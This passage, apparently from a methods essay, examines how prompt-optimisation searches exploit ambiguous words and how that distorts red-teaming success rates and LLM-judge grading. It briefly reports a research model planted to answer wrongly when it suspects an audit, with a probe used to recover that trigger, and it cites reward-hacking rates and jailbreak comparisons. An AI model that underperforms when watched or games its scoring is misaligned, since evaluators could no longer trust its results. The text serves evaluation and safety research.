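The gains were small. On Word-in-Context, where guessing gets 50%, the best of three models rose from 70.5% to 72.1%. It still got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong, so it is too unreliable to use alone as a filter. Across three models and five datasets, accuracy rose in ten cases, stayed the same in three and fell slightly in two. The extra pairs teach a model to separate different words in one sentence, which isn't quite the same as separating two senses of one word.

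### Equivalence and coherence

Liang and colleagues replace similarity with a stricter standard. They study rephrasings of exam questions that make a model give a wrong answer, and they want to exclude rephrasings that change the question. An edited question counts as equivalent to the original only if it meets all five of these conditions:

1. Each version logically implies the other.
2. The edited version adds no information beyond the original question and its answer choices.
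3. It leaves out nothing essential.
4. It keeps the original meaning.
5. It has the same correct answer.

The edited question must also be coherent, which they measure by its perplexity under GPT-2. They accept values up to 60, equivalent to a mean cross-entropy of about 4.1, well below the upper limit of 9 in *ContextBench*. Cross-entropy varies between models, but not by nearly enough to explain this gap.

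The two requirements exclude different edits. Inserting random symbols into the question makes it incoherent. Putting "Respond falsely:" in front leaves it readable, but a wrong answer then shows only that the model followed an instruction. Changing 2p to 3p also leaves the question readable, but it changes the correct answer.

By this standard the bat edit is invalid, because it adds new information by mentioning a ball. The healthcare story is harder, because even a legitimate edit has to add something, such as a hurried drafting process. Requiring equivalence would therefore reject every useful edit. A workable version would list beforehand what must not change, such as the intended sense of "rash" and the facts in the sentences the optimiser can't edit.

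A person or a model also has to apply the conditions. Liang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Mini, gave it the correct answer to make the job easier, and compared its decisions with those of two people. The model accepted every edit that either person accepted, but one person accepted only 77% of the edits it accepted, and the other only 68%. The published figures fit a sample of 52 pairs of questions, of which the model accepted 31 and the two people accepted 24 and 21. Each check also requires a call to a paid model, so Liang and colleagues saved money by checking only the more promising edits.

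### Labelling the sense

A word-sense disambiguation model can label the sense of the target word in the finished text, and the evaluator can compare that label with the intended sense. For next-word scores, the evaluator first has the language model continue the story several times, and the disambiguation model then labels "rash" in each continuation. The list of senses has to include both the adjective and the noun, which the lists in the usual benchmarks do not.

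This check would catch the bat edit if the evaluator labelled "bat" in the prompt, and it would catch "rash" whenever the model then described blisters. It would miss an edit that makes the word more likely only by association, because "rash" would still be an adjective in the finished story.

Frontier models choose the right sense of a word about 95% of the time in ordinary text, but an optimiser's text may contain words that suggest the wrong sense. Ballout, Dedert and colleagues (2024), in *FOOL ME IF YOU CAN!*, tested the effect of misleading context using 20 nouns that each have two unrelated meanings. The first set of sentences was ordinary, with context that fitted the noun's meaning. The second added a fitting adjective, as in "a crisp apple", and the third replaced it with a misleading one, as in "an innovative apple". The fourth had realistic sentences with misleading context, such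 as one about holding an apple while reading news about technology companies. The scores are F1, which here is close to the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Ordinary | Fitting adjective | Misleading adjective | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 97.0 | 97.8 | 87.4 | 68.9 |
| FLAN-T5-xxl | 99.4 | 99.6 | 93.2 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.6 | 99.0 | 79.0 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.4 | 99.8 | 90.7 | 89.0 |
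| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.8 | 99.9 | 90.7 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 99.9 | 86.0 | 95.6 |

The researchers tested BERT and FLAN-T5 by comparing the word's embedding with labelled examples, and the other models by asking a question with two options, so the two groups' results are not directly comparable. In both groups, though, one misleading adjective caused a surprisingly large drop in accuracy for models that were almost perfect on ordinary sentences.

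These are old models, and current ones may do much better. In November 2025, *MADAWSD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) still described this as the only English dataset of its kind. The paper added a Chinese one and raised scores by up to 11.3% by having copies of a model debate the word's meaning before a decision, which multiplies the number of model calls. None of these tests exactly matches the case of "rash", because the English words are all nouns in both senses. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli) also lists a word's less common senses among the remaining weaknesses of language models, and an exploit may well depend on a less common sense.

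Misleading context can cause false alarms and missed changes. A false alarm occurs if "shingles" leads the labeller to mark "rash" as a skin condition when the model used it to mean "hasty". The labeller may miss a real change if a few words about policy balance the medical ones.

When exploits are rare, even an accurate labeller can also raise many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits exploit another sense of a word, and the labeller is right 95% of the time about both kinds of edit. It flags about 48 of the 50 exploits, but also about 48 of the 950 edits that keep the original sense, so half of its flags are wrong. It is better for choosing which edits to inspect more closely than for making the final decision.

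Philippov and colleagues released a small model that labels a million words for about $0.13. At that price, labelling the target in all 76,800 candidates from a long EPO run would cost about one cent. The model scores 90.5% on their corrected test, about five points below the best large model.

### Scoring several synonyms

An honest reason for calling a plan rash should also make "hasty" and "reckless" more likely. The synonym check therefore replaces one target word with several words for the intended sense:

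```
S = (1/k) · Σ gain(v)      summed over k synonyms v, leaving out the target
```

As before, gain(v) is how much the synonym's logit rose relative to a neutral word's. The table uses invented logits for the healthcare story, with "long" as the neutral word.

| Next word | Original | Honest edit | Shingles edit | Gain, honest edit | Gain, shingles edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sound" | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
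| "rash" | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| "hasty" | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| "reckless" | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| "unwise" | 1.1 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| "long" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both edits raise the logit difference between "rash" and "sound" by 4.0, from −4.0 to 0, but the synonym score S distinguishes them. S is (2.8 + 2.1 + 1.7) / 3 = 2.2 for the honest edit, nearly as large as the gain for "rash" itself, and zero for the shingles edit.

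Adding up the probabilities of all four words, including "rash", would work less well. The logarithm of that total, measured against "long", rises by 2.4 for the honest edit and by 1.0 for the shingles edit, even though the shingles edit makes no synonym noticeably more likely. The target word contributes most of the total, so the total can rise when only that word becomes more likely.

This check can catch an association that a sense label misses, because it doesn't depend on what "rash" means in the finished sentence. But an edit that makes every critical word more likely can make the result misleading. For example, a garbled sentence might suggest that the plan was badly written, which would make "unwise" more likely too. Including a critical word with a different meaning, such as "expensive", would help. If its probability rises as much as that of "hasty", the edit has probably made the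 model more negative about the plan in general.

Choosing the synonyms takes some judgement, since few words match exactly and many have second meanings of their own. The calculation takes very little compute, because one run of the model gives the logit of every token in its vocabulary, though synonyms of several tokens need extra runs. *ContextBench* already has four unused target words for each story, and an evaluator could apply the check without writing anything new where these are close in meaning to the first. The check requires access to logits, which some companies don't provide.

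### Probes on internal activity

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. For "rash", they would collect sentences that use each sense, record the model's vector h at the word, and fit weights w and an offset b so that

```
P(skin sense) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))
```

is close to 1 for the skin condition and close to 0 for hasty. They could then apply the probe to "rash" in the edited story. It would run almost instantly, but each target word would need its own labelled sentences, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

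Probes are appealing because a model's vectors may contain information that its answers don't reveal. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) asked four models with about seven billion parameters whether sentences were ambiguous. On sentences built around ambiguous words, their average accuracy ranged from 27% to 49%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the errors came from a tendency to answer yes, and Gemma answered yes to almost everything. Linear probes applied to the last noun or the final punctuation mark reached at least 90% accuracy from the fifth layer onwards.

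The probe result provides little evidence about word senses, however. It comes from 142 variants of a single sentence, "The man saw the woman with the telescope", which is ambiguous because either person might have the telescope. The sentence stays ambiguous with "binoculars" but not with "book", because people don't use books to see. A probe could therefore score well by recognising words for optical instruments. Accuracy was only 60% to 70% at the first noun and the verb, which come before the word that determines whether the sentence is ambiguous.

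A probe for "rash" could take a similar shortcut and learn to recognise medical text. It would then flag the shingles sentence even if the model still treated the plan as hasty. Training the probe on sentences with misleading context, such as a doctor making a rash decision, should reduce this. The test also needs such sentences, or the evaluator won't know whether the training worked.

### Human review

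People can judge whether an edit gives a reason to read the target word in its intended sense, which none of the automatic checks measures directly. Without knowing the score, reviewers should read the edited text and several of the model's continuations, decide which sense the word has, and say whether the edit supports that sense. They need the continuations because text that is meaningless to a person can still influence a model.

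Reviewers will disagree about closely related senses, as lexicographers do, but they will disagree less when the senses are easier to tell apart. Three annotators labelled half of the sentences in *Trick or Neat* as ambiguous or not, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.91.

The main limit on human review is cost. If reviewers find no exploits in 20 edits, the rate could still be quite high. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, they would have to read 299 randomly chosen edits and find no exploits, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If three people each spend two minutes per edit, that takes about 30 hours, or roughly $540 at the $18 an hour that Karamolegkou and colleagues paid. This is affordable for a final sample, but not for every candidate in a search.

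### Keeping one check out of the search

If even a good check is used inside the optimisation loop to discard bad edits, the optimiser selects edits that pass it, so the search will tend to find bad edits that the check misses.

A sense labeller that catches 95% of wrong-sense edits has a 95% chance of catching an exploit if an evaluator applies it once, after the optimiser has returned the exploit. If the optimiser applies the labeller to 100 different wrong-sense candidates during its search, and the labeller's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The optimiser will return a candidate that gets through if it outscores the edits that keep the intended meaning. Real candidates resemble one another, so the chance would usually be lower, but the check is still much weaker when used during the search than when applied afterwards.

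EPO lowers cross-entropy during its search, so passing a cross-entropy filter afterwards is not independent evidence of fluency. Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of 0.00 for their final prompts, but they measured it with the same model that had rejected unsuitable prompts during the search. The model's disagreement with their two human annotators better indicates how many errors might remain.

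A check inside the loop can still improve the search. Graham and colleagues had a model that answered questions wrongly when a system log suggested that somebody was auditing it. When EPO optimised the probability of wrong answers, it found nothing that resembled the trigger. They trained a probe to detect the trigger and had EPO maximise the probe's output instead. The resulting texts were much closer to the trigger and produced wrong answers nearly every time. Training the probe required examples of the trigger in advance, but EPO was no longer optimising the model's answers directly, so the answers provided a separate measure of whether the texts worked.

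An evaluator can also hold back some checks on meaning until the search is over. For example, the search could use "hasty" and "reckless", while the evaluator saves "unwise" and a sample judged by people for the end. The held-out checks should make different mistakes from those used in the search. Language models often share errors, so a person is a better choice than a second model.

The final check also has to stay held out from the search. If the evaluator repeats the search whenever the final check flags an edit, the check becomes part of a larger loop. If the check catches 95% of exploits and ten independent searches each return an exploit, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The evaluator should therefore fix the number of searches beforehand and report every flagged edit, including those from searches that were later repeated.

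## Consequences for evaluation and red-teaming metrics

Evaluators usually publish a single figure rather than a verdict on every edit. In red teaming, where testers try to make a system misbehave, that figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader marks as having produced the unwanted behaviour. The grader may be a person, a language model or a simple rule. If it accepts an edit that relies on the wrong sense of a word, the rate rises by as much as it would for an edit that keeps the intended sense.

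### What a success rate is supposed to measure

In social science, a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as prejudice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure. A test has face validity if it looks reasonable, and content validity if its tasks cover the important aspects of the construct. Its results should also correlate with those of tests for similar constructs (convergent validity) and not with those of tests for different ones (discriminant validity).

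A success rate can meet the first two criteria and fail the others. If mentioning odd-numbered chairs in the story about Zara's job interview made "odd" more likely, the story and the target would look as reasonable as before. But "strange" and "unsuitable" would not become more likely, so the result would disagree with other measures of the same attitude.

Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52).

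### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attempt succeeds, given a definition of success, a range of goals and conditions such as the number of tries. Two rates can be compared if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity).

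Their analogy for a lack of coherence is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A 2023 paper made a similar comparison when it reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. It generated 392 responses to each request with its own method and judged the most promising one, but judged only a single response for GCG. If each response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed, so the two figures measure different things.

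The goals can also be wrong. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to break. They found that complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

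Errors by the grader are a third source of trouble. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

```
reported = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)
```

A comparison between two systems can be unfair even if the grader is equally accurate on both. In one of the paper's examples, both systems have a true success rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time about each, yet the measured rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second. This happens if the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real successes that the grader accepts, is 76% for the first system and 90% for the second, while the false positive rate (FPR), the share of failures that it accepts, is 16% for the first and 30% for the second.

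Changing the grader can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which a rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

An ambiguity exploit usually breaks measurement validity, because the grader accepts an edit that the definition of success excludes. This raises the FPR in the formula, and raises it more for methods that find more exploits. But if the designers never said which sense of "rash" they meant, the success rate doesn't estimate anything definite, and the comparison fails on coherence however accurate the grader is. It also fails on coherence if only one of the optimisers was banned from using the target word.

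The goals can also be ambiguous. In one of the ten political requests, the model was asked whether it could generate "campaign materials" for various demographic groups. Llama 3 interpreted this as a marketing campaign, which the policy on political activities doesn't cover. Several requests also began with "Can you", which could be a request for the materials or a question about whether the model can produce them. In both cases, a grader that counts any helpful reply as a violation would overstate the success rate. These requests cause the same kind of error as ambiguity exploits, but they aren't exploits themselves because no optimiser wrote them.

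### A ranking that changes after an audit

Suppose two optimisers, A and B, work on the same stories, and a grading rule counts an edit as a success if the target word ends up more likely than the natural one. Reviewers then read a random sample of 50 successes from each optimiser and reject those that work through an unintended meaning. The audited rate is the reported rate multiplied by the share of successes that reviewers accept. The numbers are invented, and the intervals use Wilson's formula.

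| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate | 60% | 55% |
| Invalid successes in the audit | 10 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Audited success rate | 48% | 53.9% |
| 95% interval for the invalid share | 11–33% | 0.4–10% |
| Audited rate at the ends of that interval | 40–53% | 49–55% |

A led by 5 points before the audit and trails by about 6 after it, but the reversal isn't certain. When the uncertainty of both audits is combined, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1 point in A's favour to 14 points in B's. If the true shares are as they appear here, evaluators would need to audit about 145 successes per method to have an 80% chance of confirming that B is better. Even that estimate leaves out the uncertainty in the reported rates, which is about 4 points either way for each method if it was run on 500 stories.

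Estimating a low exploit rate precisely takes more work. For a 95% interval, the number of successes to audit is roughly

```
n = z² · p(1 − p) / d²
  = 1.96² · 0.05 · 0.95 / 0.02²
  ≈ 457
```

Here p is the expected exploit rate of 5% and d is the margin of two percentage points. If reviewers found 23 exploits among 457 successes, the Wilson interval would run from 3.4% to 7.4%. An evaluator who only wants to describe one finished experiment can audit fewer successes. If that experiment had 300 successes, auditing 182 of them would give the same margin, but the result would apply only to those 300.

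Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against auditing one method and applying the result to both. In a test with biology questions, the judge Mistral Large was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen 2.5 7B (TPR minus FPR of 0.38) than for Gemma 3 12B (0.09). In the worst case Fiedler reports, a shared correction led to high confidence that the wrong model was better. Something similar happens in the invented example, where the two audits together found 11 invalid successes out of 100. Reducing both rates by 11% gives 53.4% for A and 49.0% for B, which keeps the original order.

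Checking an automatic judge against human labels has changed how attack methods rank. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, drawn from four open models under five attack methods. It then multiplied each method's reported success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. That method generates many responses to each request, which gives the judge more chances to mark a harmless one as harmful. The paper doesn't count how many of the errors involved ambiguous words, so it doesn't show that ambiguity caused the reversal.

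Multiplying by the chance that a flagged response is valid works when an evaluation relies on one flagged response per request, but it can also correct too much when there are several. If a request has five flagged responses and each independently has a 20% chance of being valid, at least one is valid 67% of the time, so multiplying by 20% would badly understate the method's success rate. This is less of a problem for the ranking in the invented example if each story contributes only its best edit.

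### Overstated and understated rates

Counting wrong-sense successes can falsely suggest that method A is better than method B at finding contexts of the intended kind. It can also support false claims about the model. In Zara's story, for instance, the numbered chairs would make the model look more prejudiced than the evidence warrants.

An audit of successes alone can only lower a rate, but graders also reject attempts that did succeed. With e for the invalid share of successes and m for the share of recorded failures that were really successes, the full correction is

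```
true rate = reported · (1 − e) + (1 − reported) · m
```

Suppose a check of A's failures shows that 15% were honest edits that the rule had wrongly rejected. This adds 6 points (0.40 × 0.15) to A's rate, bringing it to 54%, level with B. *A Coin Flip for Safety* skipped this check because most attempts had plainly failed, and labelling them would have used up the budget. That is understandable, but the corrected rates may be too low as a result.

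Whether a judge's errors raise or lower the measured rate of right answers depends partly on the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates true rates below 75%, where there are many wrong answers to accept, and understates those above. So the same judge may overstate a weak method's success rate and understate a strong one's.

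Discarding every wrong-sense success has its own risk. Some of them may reveal a real fault, such as a model that refuses to help a programmer kill a child process. Suppose that in 4 of A's 10 invalid successes the model did behave badly because it misread an ordinary phrase, and in the other 6 nothing of interest happened. A's reported 60% then breaks down as follows:

```
intended behaviour, intended meaning      48.0 points
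real misbehaviour through a misreading     4.8 points
no misbehaviour                            7.2 points
```

The 4.8 points don't belong in a comparison of how well A and B find the intended kind of context. But a developer who saw only the audited 48% would never learn that the model is sensitive to that wording.

### Ambiguity in the grader's instructions

Language-model graders usually follow a rubric, and an ambiguous rubric can make them accept bad answers and reject good ones. For example, if a medical rubric says "cover discharge", meaning discharge from hospital, a grader that takes it to mean discharge from a wound might accept an irrelevant answer about dressing the wound and reject a good one about going home.

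*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias. Its terms include "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification", which political traditions understand differently, so the grader has to choose an interpretation. Defining the terms helps with ambiguity but does not always remove vagueness. For example, a rubric could define "discharge" as leaving hospital without settling how much an answer must say to "cover" it.

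*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of graders being stricter or more lenient than their rubrics. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described the right filters for public code because the answer didn't explicitly call them a necessary safeguard. Another grader approved a response for using the same language as the user, English, although the rubric set a different standard.

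It is harder to say how many such errors come from ambiguous wording. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small classifier that saw the rubric but not the response predicted the grader's verdicts better than chance. The paper attributes part of the difficulty of grading to ambiguity in rubrics but doesn't establish that ambiguity is the cause. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and that alone would make verdicts partly predictable from the rubric.

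Agreement between a grader and human raters can be misleading. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that a grader can agree with a human evaluator even when the rubric doesn't determine a winner, for example when two criteria conflict and the rubric doesn't rank them. Forcing human raters to choose one answer can hide the problem. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studied items with more than one defensible rating. The grader selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for multiple defensible ratings. For an ambiguous criterion, evaluators should therefore ask people which readings are acceptable before measuring agreement on any one of them.

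### What a report should contain

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, lists what a defensible report on reward hacking should state. Reward hacking, much like specification gaming, means raising a measured objective without achieving the intended outcome. The list is an untested recommendation, but it applies easily to the healthcare story.

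| What the report should state | In the "rash" example |
|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Whether the rate counts edits, stories or whole searches |
| Opportunity to inspect the tests or scoring code | Whether the optimiser received logits, the grader's verdicts or the rubric |
| Number of independent runs | How many searches each story had, including those that failed |
| Rule for deciding what is an exploit | The intended sense, who judged it and how they settled disagreements |
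| Whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed | Whether the optimiser still succeeds when the target is "hasty" |

Wrong-sense edits are sometimes too rare to justify this much documentation. The only published count for EPO is one story in 20. If B has no exploits, A keeps its lead unless its exploit rate exceeds the lead divided by its reported rate. In the invented example, that threshold is 5/60, or 8.3%, so an exploit rate of 5% wouldn't change the order. A lead of 20 points would survive even if a quarter of A's successes were invalid.

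Twenty stories are too few to show that the rate is low, and it may differ greatly between systems. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a benchmark of reward hacking with tools, on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and a related model with more reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. Those exploits didn't involve word senses, but the gap suggests that a low rate in one system is weak evidence of a low rate in another. Evaluators therefore have to weigh the effort each precaution takes against how close the results are.

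Stating the intended sense before the search takes almost no effort. The 100 stories in *ContextBench* would need 100 short notes. This is worth doing even if exploits are rare, because nobody can show that they are rare without knowing what counts as one.

Publishing the winning edits also takes little effort, and it lets other people count exploits for themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues found that flaws in a comparison are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records, and they had to run new experiments for their own case study. The main risk of publishing is that some red-teaming prompts could help people misuse a system. Developers could show those prompts to an outside auditor and publish the rest.

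Auditing is the expensive part. If each reviewer spends two minutes per edit, having three people check 457 edits takes about 46 hours and costs roughly $820. A sample of 50 may be enough when one method leads by 20 points, but if the lead is 2 points, even several hundred edits may not show which method is better, and it would be more honest to report a tie. Reports should give both the raw and audited rates, with the size of the audit and an interval. The raw rate is useful because readers may disagree with the reviewers and older papers usually contain only raw rates.

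Ulurmak and Kurban advise against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. For ambiguity exploits, a report could count changes of sense, boosts to a word's form and misreadings by the grader separately. Telling these apart takes extra runs of the model and some judgement. The counts will also be too small for meaningful percentages, since ten exploits split three ways leave only three or four of each, so it would be better to list each case with a sentence of explanation.

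Using several target words keeps a result from depending on the peculiarities of any one word. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes a similar argument about benchmarks. Several tests of mathematical reasoning should give broadly similar results if they measure the same ability. Likewise, a search method that succeeds with the target word "rash" should also succeed with "hasty" and "reckless".

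Running a separate search for each word multiplies the computing time. At the 200 seconds per run that Thompson and colleagues reported for EPO, one search for each of the 100 stories takes under six hours, while searching all 500 combinations of story and target takes about 28 hours. This is practical for a small model but may not be for a large one. Scoring the finished edits with other words is much faster, but it can't show which exploits would have turned up in a search aimed at those words. Reports should also give the success rate for each word, since an average over many words could hide one, such as "rash", that accounts for most of the exploits.
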